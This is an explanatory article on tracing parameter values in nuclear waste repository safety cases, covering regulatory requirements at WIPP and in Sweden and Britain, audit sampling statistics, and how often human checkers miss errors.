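# Traceability audits of parameter values in safety cases for high-consequence facilities

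## What it means to trace a number in a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and organisations that want to bury radioactive waste write safety cases, and researchers have begun to adapt the format to AI systems. Much of the evidence is numerical. Analysts measure or estimate properties of a facility and its surroundings, feed the numbers into computer models and compare the output with a limit. Each number, range or probability distribution used as an input is a parameter value. A traceability audit tests parameter values one at a time. The auditor follows a value back to the records that justify it and forward to the calculation that uses it, and notes any point where it can't be traced further.

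The example here is a deep repository for radioactive waste. Its developer puts waste into tunnels far below ground, surrounds it with barriers such as canisters and clay, and eventually seals the tunnels. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), in *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013), defines the safety case for such a facility as "a formal compilation of evidence, analyses and arguments" behind the claim that the repository will be safe. To support decisions, the developer presents a new version at each major step, such as construction, operation and closure, and the regulator gives permission only if it accepts the case. Early versions can rely on generic assumptions about the rock, but the version for a construction licence needs facts about the actual site.

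### Why nobody can check the result by eye

The most dangerous waste needs isolation for hundreds of thousands of years, so no developer can test a repository by waiting to see whether it leaks. Developers instead use a performance assessment, a set of calculations that estimates how the repository will behave and what it could release. An error in one input can completely change the result.

Sorption shows how. Many radioactive elements stick to rock as groundwater carries them along, which slows them down. Chemists measure the effect by shaking crushed rock in a solution of the element and finding out how much stays dissolved. They report a distribution coefficient, $K_d$:

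$$K_d = \frac{C_0 - C}{C}\cdot\frac{V}{m}$$

Here $C_0$ and $C$ are the concentrations before and after shaking, $V$ is the volume of solution and $m$ the mass of rock. Suppose that one gram of rock in 20 millilitres of solution brings the concentration down from 1,000 units to 200. Then $K_d$ is 4 × 20 = 80 millilitres per gram, which is the same thing as 0.08 cubic metres per kilogram. In the simplest transport model, the element travels more slowly than the water by a factor

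$$R = 1 + \frac{\rho K_d}{\theta}$$

where $\rho$ is the dry density of the rock and $\theta$ its porosity. With a density of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a porosity of 0.2, $R$ is 801. If groundwater needs 100 years to reach the surface, the element needs about 80,000. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so roughly a tenth of it would survive the journey. (Apart from the half-life, these figures are illustrative.)

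Now suppose that the laboratory reported millilitres per gram, the code requires cubic metres per kilogram, and an analyst types 80 instead of 0.08. The calculated journey takes 80 million years and no plutonium arrives. The code runs without an error message, and both numbers look plausible. The mistake also reduces the calculated dose to zero, which gives the analyst much less reason to look for an error than a dose above the limit would.

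Statistics don't help to trace a number, although they can appear to. The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies. EPA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Criteria for the Certification and Re-certification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant's Compliance* (2006), require DOE to write a probability distribution for each uncertain parameter and draw random samples from its full range. DOE then uses the samples to compute curves that give the probability of exceeding each level of release over 10,000 years. It must produce enough curves that, at two specified release levels, the highest has at least a 0.95 probability of exceeding the 99th percentile of all possible curves. If the draws are independent, the chance that $n$ curves all fall below that percentile is $0.99^n$,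 so DOE needs $0.99^n \le 0.05$, which means at least 299 curves. DOE must also show, with 95 percent statistical confidence, that the mean of all possible curves meets the containment limit.

That confidence accounts only for the error from random sampling. EPA defines "all possible curves" as those that the parameter values in the assessment can generate. If somebody enters a distribution a thousand times too high, the error affects all 299 curves, but the statistical confidence doesn't change.

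### The chain of records

A sorption value passes through a chain of records between the laboratory measurement and the licence decision. The table lists these records in order.

| Link | In the sorption example | What can break |
|---|---|---|
| Raw measurement | Instrument readings for the solution before and after shaking | A drifting instrument; a swapped sample |
| Laboratory record | Notebook page with date, sample number, water chemistry and operator | A missing page; a sample number that leads to no known piece of rock |
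| Data reduction | Spreadsheet that turns readings into $K_d$ | A wrong formula; outliers dropped without a reason |
| Chosen value or distribution | A range for plutonium in this rock, with a shape | An undocumented judgement about how wide the range should be |
| Qualification decision | Signed statement that the data are fit for this use | A signature that covers an earlier data set or different conditions |
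| Database entry | The value under a parameter name, with units and a source | A copying error; wrong units; a missing source |
| Code input file | The line that the transport code reads | An old version of the value; a missing conversion |
| Result | A release curve from one identifiable run | A report that quotes a run other than the final one |
| Claim | "Releases stay below the limit" | A sentence that nobody updated when the result changed |

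Outsiders tend to overlook data qualification, the documented decision that data are fit for a stated use in the safety case. A test in fresh water, for example, may support a value for shallow groundwater but be useless for the salty water at repository depth. Without a record of the qualification decision, an auditor can trace a value back to the notebook and still not know why anybody thought the measurement applied.

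A value is traceable if a reader can follow it through records to its origin and to every place where analysts use it. A backward trace goes from the safety case to the source record, and a forward trace goes from the source record to the calculation.

Backward and forward traces catch different errors. An auditor who works backward from the printed value of 0.08 will arrive at the laboratory, find everything in order, and never open the input file that contains 80. Finding that error takes a forward trace. A forward trace can also reveal omitted data. If the laboratory ran twelve tests and the analyst based the range on nine, every reference in the safety case will lead to those nine, and only an auditor who starts from the laboratory notebook will find the other three.

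The word "chain" is also slightly too simple, because one experiment may support several parameter values, and several codes may use the same value. A forward trace then ends in several places, and one input file may contain the current number while another contains last year's.

### Traceable, correct, justified, important

A reviewer who reports that a value "checks out" could mean four different things. The value may be traceable, meaning that the records exist and connect. It may be copied correctly, with the same number and units in every record. It may be technically sound, meaning that the data support it for the particular rock and water in question. Or it may matter too little to be a concern.

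A value can pass any one of these tests and fail another. If the data report (the document in which a developer collects and justifies its input values) gives 0.08 and the input file contains 80, the value was copied wrongly, but someone can notice the error because the value is traceable. A number can also be copied correctly into every document and still be untraceable, because its reference leads to an older report, which cites a still older one, which cites a conversation.

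Any careful person can check that two numbers match, but judging whether a value is technically justified takes subject expertise. For example, it takes a geochemist to decide whether a fresh-water test supports a value for brine. A badly chosen value can be fully documented, so tracing every value successfully does not establish that any of them is right.

Analysts can compute a parameter's importance with a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the result changes when an input changes, but the answer depends on the values already in the model. With the correct coefficient of 0.08, halving or doubling it moves the surviving share of plutonium to about a third or about one percent, so the parameter matters. If the input file has 80 instead, the release stays at zero whether the analyst halves or doubles the coefficient. Plutonium sorption then appears irrelevant, and an auditor who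 checks only the parameters ranked as important will miss the error.

### What the US rules require

EPA sets its requirements for WIPP in two sections of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, quoted here as in force in July 2026. One of them, *§ 194.22 Quality assurance* (eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition), covers how the work is done. Quality assurance (QA) means the planned procedures and records meant to show that people did the work as required. DOE must run a QA programme that follows standards of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) from 1989 and 1990. Its application must show that it has established and executed the programme in eight areas, including field measurements, computer codes, expert judgement and "the collection of data and information used to support compliance application(s)". EPA's *CCA CARD 22* (1998), part of the agency's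 review of DOE's first application, notes that the ASME standards contain numerous requirements that Part 194 does not repeat.

Old data posed a problem. Congress had authorised the plant under a defence act of 1980, and Part 194 took effect only in April 1996, so DOE held data that predated the required QA programme. Paragraph (b) allows DOE to qualify such data under a methodology that EPA approves, by one or more of four methods:

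- peer review of a kind compatible with NUREG-1297, a 1988 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission
- corroborating data
- confirmatory testing
- a QA programme "equivalent in effect" to the ASME standards

Of the ways to qualify existing data, only the equivalent QA programme depends on the original laboratory's controls. Peer reviewers can accept a sorption value whose laboratory notebook is lost, and new tests can confirm it. The value then counts as qualified, but a backward trace ends at the qualification record and does not reach the original measurement. This seems a reasonable way to keep good old measurements in use, but an audit report ought to treat "qualified" and "traceable to the raw measurement" as separate findings.

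Under paragraph (c), DOE must describe, "to the extent practicable", how it has assessed all its data for five characteristics. Accuracy is agreement with an accepted reference or true value. Precision is the mutual agreement of comparable data, which DOE must express as a standard deviation. Representativeness is how well the data portray the relevant population, parameter or environmental conditions, and the fresh-water test is not representative. Completeness is the amount of valid data obtained compared with the amount expected, so reporting it honestly would reveal the three unused tests. Comparability is the confidence with which an analyst can compare one data set with another.

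Paragraph (d) requires the application to demonstrate "how all data are qualified for use in the demonstration of compliance", with no exception for what is impracticable. The requirement includes parameters that DOE considers minor. Under paragraph (e), EPA then verifies that the programme is carried out, through inspections and record reviews that may include audits.

eCFR's *§ 194.23 Models and computer codes* concerns the documents themselves. Paragraph (c)(4) is the nearest thing in the rules to a list of the links between laboratory and code. DOE must describe in detail how it collected its data, where the data came from, how analysts reduced them, and how the outcome became an input to the code, a step that the rule calls "code input parameter development". Paragraph (c)(2) adds an explanation of each input and output variable and parameter, with parameter name and units as the stated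 example, which is the information an analyst needs to avoid typing 80. Under paragraph (c)(6) DOE must also explain how its models treat correlation between parameters, since two individually sound distributions can still produce impossible combinations.

Neither section uses the word "traceable". DOE must supply the records for most of the links, but the two sections do not specify how it should connect a given database entry to a given notebook page. EPA has other means of making the connection. Another section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires DOE to give EPA's representatives any records it keeps on the plant, within 30 days if they are not immediately available. EPA may also run independent simulations, for which DOE must supply data files and source code on the same terms. These simulations are a limited check on inputs, because if EPA reruns the calculation with DOE's own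 input file, it will reproduce any errors caused by that file.

EPA addresses undocumented judgement in a separate section, § 194.26. It lets DOE use expert judgement in an application, but not in place of information that DOE could reasonably have collected by measurement or experiment. DOE must name the experts and their employers and document what it asked them, what background material they received and how they reasoned. It must also provide the opinions of every expert in a formal elicitation, including those it did not use. A panel normally needs at least five members, and at least two-thirds of them must come from outside DOE and its contractors. These strict requirements are effective only when DOE recognises that it is using expert judgement, and it may not recognise a judgement such as an analyst's decision to widen a range "to be safe".

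### International and British expectations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets its requirements for disposal facilities in a 2011 standard, SSR-5. NEA reprints its passages on the safety case, which cover quality in general terms. The safety case has to address the management system that ensures quality "for all aspects important to safety", and the safety assessment has to identify any significant deficiency in data that might affect the results. An untraceable value for an important parameter is surely such a deficiency, but the reader has to infer this.

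NEA states more explicitly that technical readers must be able to trace "all key assumptions, data and their bases", either in the safety case itself or in supporting records that they can easily obtain. It asks developers to document research results traceably and to record clearly how they used them. It also insists on a single factual basis for the safety case, including all brochures and summaries that present it. Its generic flowchart for building a safety case includes a step at which the developer freezes key data so that analysts don't work from changing values. The requirement leaves room for argument because somebody has to decide which data are key before anyone has traced them.

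Five years later, NEA dropped that qualifier in *Managing Information and Requirements in Geological Disposal Programmes* (2018), which summarised questionnaire answers from eleven organisations, mostly developers, in ten countries. The report describes a recognised need for clear records of all decisions about "parameter values, ranges or probability density functions", and says those decisions and data "need to be readily traceable to their various sources". It should "ideally" be possible to find the rationale without undue difficulty, which is a weaker requirement. NEA also wants everyone on a project to use the same quality-controlled data at a given stage.

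The difference between a value's source and its rationale matters in practice because the rationale is easier to lose. Repository projects run for decades, and relevant information ends up in paper reports, electronic files, meeting minutes and press releases. NEA acknowledges that even undocumented comments and opinions can be relevant. A report from 1985 may still be on a shelf, but the person who preferred one measurement to another may have retired without recording why. None of this guidance binds anyone as EPA's rule binds DOE, and the 2018 principles are the organisations' own account of their aims, so they are poor evidence of what those organisations achieve.

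Great Britain leaves more of the method to the operator. The standard nuclear site licence requires the operator to produce "an adequate safety case", and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges adequacy with the help of its Safety Assessment Principles, most of which are guidance for inspectors and have no direct legal force. The edition in force in October 2026 is *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), as revised in January 2020. The relevant principles are AV.1 to AV.8, which ONR guidance describes as covering "assurance of validity of data and models". The guidance adds that operators should validate calculation methods before using them to produce a safety case. Validity in this sense belongs with technical justification. A poorly documented value can still be valid for its use, but an inspector will find its validity hard to establish.

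ONR expects to replace that edition in December, after consulting on a new text from 27 July to 18 September 2026 (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). In the consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the safety case "sets out the trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence", which is the direction of a backward trace. The evidence has to be "verifiable" and the references accessible. ONR wants the amount of detail to match the size of the risk, so a parameter of little consequence would need less support than one that decides the result. This differs from the American requirement that all data be qualified. Under the draft, operators should also make it clear to the reader where artificial intelligence has had a substantial influence on content or analysis, because its use is a new way for the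 origin of a number to be lost.

### A developer's own procedure

Analysts receive rules of this kind as internal instructions. SKB, the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company, wrote such instructions for SR-Site, the safety assessment behind its application to build a repository for spent nuclear fuel. Nyström, Hedin and Skagius (2006) describe the system in *Quality assurance plan for the safety assessment SR-Site*, and SKB approved version 3.0 of their plan in February 2009. One of the plan's stated objectives is to show how the project derives appropriate data and uses them "in a quality assured and traceable manner". The plan also acknowledges that "no QA system will rigorously prove" that an assessment has included every relevant factor and handled it properly.

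To set a parameter value, experts first write documents that summarise what they know about the quantity, with outside review if the data are essential. SKB's assessment team then selects the value and its uncertainty from those documents, and the experts comment on the selection. The value and its justification go into the Data Report, and a separate task description describes how the modeller should carry out the calculation. Before SKB relies on the final calculations, somebody compares the data the modeller used with the qualified data in the Data Report and files the outcome in SKBdoc, the company's document system. This comparison is a short forward trace from the Data Report to the calculation, while the earlier steps make a backward trace possible.

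The plan also covers judgement, which it describes as permeating the whole assessment. SKB must be able to tell which expert made which judgement at each step, and it keeps a list of approved experts with references to their credentials. It has no particular procedures for choosing them. The approved version of the plan has "In progress" where the list's document number should be.

Old material gets lighter treatment in SR-Site than at WIPP. Many SR-Site reports cite older or external documents that never had a documented factual review. An SKB author qualifies such a document inside the report that cites it, and the people who review that report for factual accuracy also review the qualification. This sensibly limits the effort to references that are used, but the same few reviewers have to judge both the new report and the fitness of the documents it relies on.

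SKB tested the arrangement early, with an internal audit on 30 September and 1 October 2008. The auditors examined whether the plan and its instructions were appropriate and whether the project applied them. They recorded four nonconformities and five observations or opportunities for improvement, and the project ordered a second audit for the first half of 2009. Nyström and colleagues do not list the nonconformities in the plan, so the four could be missing signatures or broken links between data and calculations.

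*Instruction for model and data quality assurance for the SR-PSU project* (Vahlund, 2011) gives more procedural detail, for a different SKB assessment. It starts from a flowchart of the modelling tasks and the data passed between them. The flowchart determines what belongs in the Data Report. Data sets that are too large or awkward to print go into a central store under version control, so that earlier revisions remain recoverable, and each needs a reference to the matching chapter of the Data Report. Planning documents should give the location and version of the input data. The calculation report should let a qualified person reconstruct the work, and it should mention even "hard-wired" data, which are values written into the code that don't appear in any input file.

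Of the weak points, Vahlund takes the most care over timing. The Data Report is qualified late in the project, so modellers begin with preliminary values, and someone must later verify that these agree with the final ones. If nobody does, any superseded number stays in the calculation while the Data Report prints its replacement. SKB also revised the instruction itself, reissuing it in July 2015 with what the revision register lists as "adjustments to actual approach".

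Unit conversions fall outside the QA routine. Vahlund classes them, along with the pre- and post-processing of data, as "simpler, easily verified calculations" that do not count as assessment calculations. Whoever uses a data set from the central store is responsible for converting it into a form that suits the analysis. Vahlund expects the calculation report to explain how input data became code-specific input, so a careful modeller would record the conversion, but staff need not follow the template for that report. The 80 would enter at this step. A checker who finds 0.08 in the Data Report and 80 in the input file has to work out whether the difference is a conversion or a mistake, and may have only the modeller's account to rely on.

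## Choosing which values to check, and how many errors checks miss

Finding out whether the 80 is a mistake or a conversion could take an auditor half a day and a call to the modeller. Few audit teams have time to do that for every number in a safety case, so most trace only a selection. How they choose it determines what they can conclude about the remaining values. People who compare records by eye also miss a large share of the errors in the values they do trace.

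### Random samples and judgement-based samples

Financial auditors also have to choose which invoices to check. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of an international standard, defines statistical sampling as selecting items at random and using probability theory to evaluate the results, including the risk that the sample is misleading. Even a sample of eight values can be statistical if it meets both conditions. Any other sample is non-statistical, including a thousand values that an experienced reviewer picked by judgement.

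Picking values without a system doesn't make a sample random. IAASA calls this haphazard selection and rules it out for statistical sampling. It also warns auditors who select this way not to avoid items that are hard to locate. This warning matters more in a traceability audit than in an ordinary one, because a value whose records are hard to find is quite likely to be untraceable.

The American standard leaves more room for judgement. Under *AS 2315*, which the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board applies to auditors of listed companies, either a statistical or a non-statistical sample can provide sufficient evidence, but a properly applied non-statistical sample should be about as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger. Spot checks, in which a reviewer checks a few values chosen by judgement or convenience, can fall short of both standards because every item should have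 a chance of selection. A reviewer who picks the eight parameters he considers most important gives the others none. *AS 2315* also excludes from its guidance cases where an auditor examines a few transactions only to understand how a company operates, and many spot checks of technical documents seem closer to that than to sampling.

A spot check can still be the fastest way to find an error. A geochemist who knows that measurements in brine are scarce will probably find a bad sorption value sooner by choosing which values to check than by sampling at random. But her results cover only the values she checked, so even if she finds no errors, she can't estimate the error rate in the rest. SCDM's *Measuring Data Quality* (2024), guidance from a professional society for clinical trial data managers, likewise allows errors in a sample to be generalised to the whole data set only if the sampling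 was valid.

A random sample also needs a complete list to draw from, and IAASA requires auditors to obtain evidence that their list is complete. The parameter database is the obvious list for a safety case, but it may omit the "hard-wired" values that Vahlund's instruction mentions, which exist only in the code. It also omits the three unused sorption tests from the earlier example. PCAOB points out that auditors of company accounts can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and have to sample from a source that includes them. For the sorption tests, that source is the laboratory notebook.

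The auditor must also decide in advance what counts as an error, because two people could trace the same value and disagree about whether an outdated report number is a defect. Missing documents are easier to classify. If the auditor can't apply the planned check or a suitable alternative to a selected item, for instance because the documents are lost, IAASA requires her to count the item as a deviation or misstatement rather than replace it with an easier one. In a traceability audit, a lost record is itself the kind of defect she is looking for.

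### What a clean random sample shows

Suppose that $D$ of $N$ values are defective and an auditor draws $n$ of them at random without repeats. The chance that the sample contains no defective value is

$$P(\text{none}) = \frac{\binom{N-D}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $n$ values from the whole list, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose them from the sound values only.

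A review at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant included about 1,600 parameters. If $N$ = 1,600 and 5 percent of the values are defective, $D$ is 80. The first value drawn is sound with probability 1,520/1,600, the second is sound with probability 1,519/1,599 if the first was, and so on. The product of these fractions first falls below 0.05 at the 58th draw, so 58 checks give a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one defective value. If 1 percent are defective ($D$ = 16), the auditor needs 272 checks. If only one value is defective, the formula reduces to $(1{,}600-n)/1{,}600$ and she needs 1,520 checks, nearly the whole list.

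When the list is very long, removing one value hardly changes the odds for the next draw, and the formula simplifies to $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the share of defective values. The table gives both versions. Its last column assumes a checker who recognises only 60 percent of the errors she looks at.

| Share of values defective | Checks needed, 1,600 values | Checks needed, very long list | Very long list, checker catches 60% |
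|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 | 49 |
| 5% | 58 | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 142 | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 272 | 299 | 498 |

The length of the list makes little difference to the sample size, as both auditing standards note. An auditor needs almost as many checks for 1,600 values as for a million. The 299 in the table is also the number of release curves that EPA's rule implies for WIPP, because both come from $0.99^n \le 0.05$.

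The formula also works in reverse. Suppose an auditor draws eight values at random, the same number as the data sets in a spot check of the Swedish spent fuel repository, and finds nothing wrong. The highest error rate still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence satisfies $(1-p)^8 = 0.05$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31$$

Eight clean checks are still consistent with an error rate of 31 percent, or about 500 wrong values out of 1,600. The auditor has no evidence that the rate is close to that, but if it were higher, a sample of eight would come up clean less than one time in twenty.

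A sample of eight chosen by judgement doesn't support even this weak statement. The formula requires every set of eight values to be equally likely to be chosen, and nobody knows how likely a particular reviewer was to pick a particular set. He may have chosen the values he suspected most, in which case the rest are probably better than the sample, or he may have chosen the best-documented chapter because it was easy to read.

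A sample with an error in it supports a weaker conclusion than a clean sample of the same size. In PCAOB's example, an auditor can tolerate a 5 percent deviation rate and finds no deviations in 60 items. She may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low, but if she finds two or more deviations, she may conclude that the risk is too high. If the true rate is 5 percent, a sample of 60 has no deviations about 4.6 percent of the time, at most one 19 percent of the time, and at most two 42 percent of the time. To allow for one error and keep 95 percent confidence, she would have to plan for 93 checks from the start.

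### Errors that come in groups

Errors in a safety case often share a cause. A drifting instrument affects every value from one laboratory, and a wrong spreadsheet formula affects every value an analyst calculated with it.

Suppose one laboratory supplied 20 of the 1,600 values and all 20 are wrong. A simple random sample of 58 values will miss all of them 48 percent of the time. The auditor then concludes that fewer than 5 percent of the values are defective, which is correct because the true figure is 1.25 percent. But those 20 may include every sorption value for one rock layer. The formula still holds, because it depends only on how many values are defective and not on where they came from. However, an average defect rate for the whole safety case is a poor description of errors concentrated in one part of it.

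The arithmetic does fail if the auditor saves time by pulling whole reports off the shelf. Say she picks six reports at random and checks ten values in each, which makes 60 checks. If one report in twenty is wrong from beginning to end, the chance that all six are sound is $0.95^6$, or 74 percent. A true random sample of 60 values would have missed the problem less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size,

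$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of values checked per report and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same report. With $\rho$ = 1, her 60 checks count as six. With $\rho$ = 0.5 they count as about eleven. IAASA discourages the similar practice of selecting a run of neighbouring items, because such items tend to resemble each other.

To make sure a sample covers every supplier or other group, auditors usually use stratified sampling. The auditor divides the list of values into these groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. If the groups are suppliers, checking one value from each is enough to expose a supplier whose values are all wrong, provided that the auditor recognises the error. But conclusions about one stratum don't apply to the others, and drawing separate conclusions about each takes many more checks. If ten suppliers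 each provided 160 values, the auditor needs 49 checks per supplier to have a 95 percent chance of catching a 5 percent error rate in a given supplier's values. That is 490 checks in total, compared with 58 for the same chance of catching a 5 percent error rate in the list as a whole.

An auditor can also stratify by importance. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, and to sample from the rest. An auditor might trace all of the 100 parameters that most affect the calculated dose and draw 58 of the remaining 1,500 at random. With these 158 checks, she can vouch for each of the 100 and, if the random sample has no defects, state that fewer than 5 percent of the others are defective. This is probably the best use of limited time if the importance ranking is right.

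But a wrong value can distort the ranking. The mistyped 80 puts plutonium sorption among the 1,500, where it has about a 4 percent chance of selection. Financial auditors face a similar problem with monetary unit sampling. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its recorded value, so an invoice entered far too low is unlikely to be picked. One remedy is to rank parameters by how much they could matter over their whole physically plausible range, not only near the value in the model.

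### Following one result, or one error

Auditors can also start from a single result, such as one release curve, and trace every input through every link back to the measurements. This lets them check the transfers between records kept by different people, where old versions get used and conversions get missed. If each of the nine links in the chain described earlier breaks independently for one value in a hundred, then $1-0.99^9$, or 8.6 percent, of values have a break somewhere. An auditor who compares only the data report with the database would find breaks in about 1 percent of values.

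The inputs behind a single result share a modelling team, a code and often a date. An auditor who finds ten thousand correct numbers behind one curve therefore has poor evidence about a curve that another group calculated. She can say that the result she examined is traceable, and perhaps that the system can produce a traceable result.

An auditor can also draw values until she finds an error and then check related values. IAASA describes the second step. If deviations share a feature, such as a location or a period of time, the auditor may identify every item with that feature and extend the checks to all of them. Clustering makes errors easy to miss at first, but it helps here, because finding one of a laboratory's twenty bad values leads the auditor to the other nineteen.

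This strategy is good for finding causes but bad for estimating error rates. An auditor who finds her first error on the tenth value and reports an error rate of 10 percent is using a biased method. If the true rate is 5 percent, estimates made this way average about 16 percent, because an error found early produces a very high estimate. She can avoid the bias by fixing the size of the random sample in advance, completing it whatever she finds, and keeping the outward search and its findings separate.

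IAASA treats a true anomaly as extremely rare. Before setting a deviation aside as unrepresentative, an auditor must do additional work and reach "a high degree of certainty" that it doesn't affect the rest. Operators who receive a finding about one missing signature would do well to apply the same rule, rather than correct the error and assume it was a one-off.

### When the checker misses the error

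Except in the last column of the table, these calculations assume that an auditor who checks a defective value notices the defect. Auditing standards count failures to notice defects as part of "nonsampling risk". The PCAOB acknowledges that an auditor may check every item and still miss an error. It adds, in a paragraph it has amended with effect from 15 December 2026, that planning, supervision and proper conduct of the firm's practice can make this risk negligible.

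If a fraction $p$ of the values in a long list are wrong, and a checker recognises a fraction $q$ of the errors she looks at, the chance that $n$ random checks find nothing is $(1-pq)^n$. With $p$ = 0.05 and $q$ = 0.6, she needs 99 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, instead of the 59 she would need if she recognised every error. If she finds no errors in eight checks with the same $q$, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the error rate is 52 percent.

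Checking every value removes the sampling problem, but the checks can still miss errors. If 80 of 1,600 values are wrong, a full review that catches 60 percent of the errors finds about 48 and leaves about 32. If only one value is wrong, the review has a 60 percent chance of finding it, and the sample can't be enlarged to improve that chance. Even a full review that finds nothing can't exclude three errors at 95 percent confidence, since the chance of missing all three is $0.4^3$, or 6.4 percent.

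The obvious remedy is to add a second checker. If each checker catches 60 percent of errors and their misses are independent, two checkers catch 84 percent and three catch 94 percent. The best available evidence on whether misses are independent comes from spreadsheets.

### Experiments with spreadsheets and programs

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, put eight errors into a spreadsheet and asked sixty information systems students to find them. The students worked alone first, then inspected the spreadsheet again in twenty groups of three. Panko took care to keep them from rushing. Individuals caught 63 percent of the errors. Groups caught 83 percent, according to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), which also reports that the gain came from the errors that individuals had the most trouble finding.

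Three checkers who each catch 63 percent of errors independently should together catch 95 percent. Panko observed a lower rate, which makes sense if some errors are harder to find than others. For example, if each checker finds 95 percent of the easier half of the errors but only 31 percent of the harder half, one checker catches 63 percent on average and three catch 84 percent, close to what Panko observed. This split is invented, and others would fit too. A second or third checker helps, but the remaining errors are mostly difficult ones that further checkers are also likely to miss.

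The groups' discussion seems to have added little beyond the pooling of lists. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) tested this by combining the results of participants who had worked alone into every possible group of three. On average, these hypothetical groups corrected 81 percent of the errors. An older experiment with 59 experienced professionals suggests the same. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, the participants used seven methods to test a small program, and the most effective methods used pairs who worked independently and then pooled their findings. Individuals differed enormously, so an average detection rate is a poor guide to any one auditor's performance.

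Planted errors might be easier or harder to find than real ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) avoided this problem by using errors that people had made naturally. Inspectors, who didn't know whether their spreadsheet contained any errors, found 54 of 97, or 56 percent. Two programs for flagging suspicious cells did much worse, making correct detections in 0.25 percent of their opportunities. The programs did relatively well on the kinds of errors that people found easily, so they couldn't compensate for human weaknesses.

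*Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that individual inspectors find 50 to 60 percent of errors in software and spreadsheets, and a smaller share when they work faster. An audit plan that requires more values to be checked per day may therefore find fewer errors per value.

These figures apply only roughly to safety cases. Much of the spreadsheet work used students, and the task was to find faults in a model's logic. Checking that two documents both give 0.08 is easier, and a careful person should catch more than 60 percent of errors. Deciding whether a reference really supports a range for plutonium in brine is harder, and the same person may do worse. The result about the software doesn't apply to a program that compares two databases line by line. Such a program should catch every mismatch it is built to catch, provided it has been programmed to handle the units. Sixty percent is a sensible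 planning figure for an audit that involves reading and judgement, until the team has measured its own rate.

Measuring it is not difficult. An audit manager can plant known errors in copies of the records and count how many the team finds. Or two auditors can check the same values independently and compare lists. If one finds $a$ errors, the other finds $b$, and $m$ errors are on both lists, an estimate of the total is

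$$\hat{D} = \frac{ab}{m}$$

If one auditor finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimate is 20 errors. The auditors have found 16 different errors, so about four remain. This estimate tends to be too low, because both auditors tend to find the easy errors, which inflates $m$, the number in common. With the invented split between easy and difficult errors, two auditors facing 100 errors would find 63 each, with 50 in common, and the estimate would be 79.

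The nuclear industry also has a tradition of treating people as fallible components. Its standard reference is NUREG/CR-1278, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook of human reliability analysis. The handbook discusses conditions that affect human performance, including working hours, breaks, the adequacy of tools and supplies, and the actions of other people, all of which plausibly affect someone reading laboratory notebooks. But the handbook is about people who operate plant equipment using displays and manual controls, so a probability that a second operator will overlook a wrongly set valve shouldn't be used in a calculation about documents without separate evidence.

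### Source data verification in clinical trials

Clinical trials provide data from real checkers on a much larger scale. Hospital staff copy facts from medical records into a trial's forms, and a monitor later compares the forms with the records. This comparison, known as source data verification (SDV), is a backward trace across one link. Drug companies have often done it for every data point, and it can account for up to a quarter of a trial's cost.

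*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors. The researchers attributed a correction to source data verification (SDV) if it followed a monitor's query, or if it came soon after a verification and no other query explained it. All checking methods together changed 3.7 percent of the data. SDV changed 1.1 percent in the median trial. The researchers concluded that SDV has a negligible effect on data quality. They worked for drug companies, which pay for SDV, and for Medidata, the software company whose database they used.

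The 1.1 percent is a correction rate and doesn't measure how well the monitors checked. SDV would change 1.1 percent of the data if 2 percent of the entries were wrong and monitors caught 55 percent of those errors, but also if 11 percent were wrong and monitors caught 10 percent. Errors would remain in 0.9 percent of the entries in the first case and 9.9 percent in the second.

Two other results from Sheetz and colleagues are more useful for an auditor of safety cases. Eight companies reported 1,376 major or critical findings from their internal audits, and linked 11 percent of them to SDV and 39 percent to source data review, in which a monitor reads the original records to judge whether they are adequate and whether staff followed the protocol. So serious deficiencies were more often of a kind that comparing numbers would not reveal. Staff also entered a median of 7.5 percent of adverse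 events, the medical problems that patients suffer during a trial, within a day of a monitor's check, and 11.8 percent within a week. Some of these entries were delayed for other reasons, but others were probably made because monitors read the medical record and found events missing from the forms, as a forward trace would.

Ten years later, Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, searched the literature for the missing detection rate. They reviewed 28 articles, 16 of them with quantitative results, and found no study that had measured the accuracy of SDV against the truth. Every study compared one fallible check with another. The industry apparently doesn't know what fraction of errors SDV catches, even though it spends a large share of its trial budgets on it.

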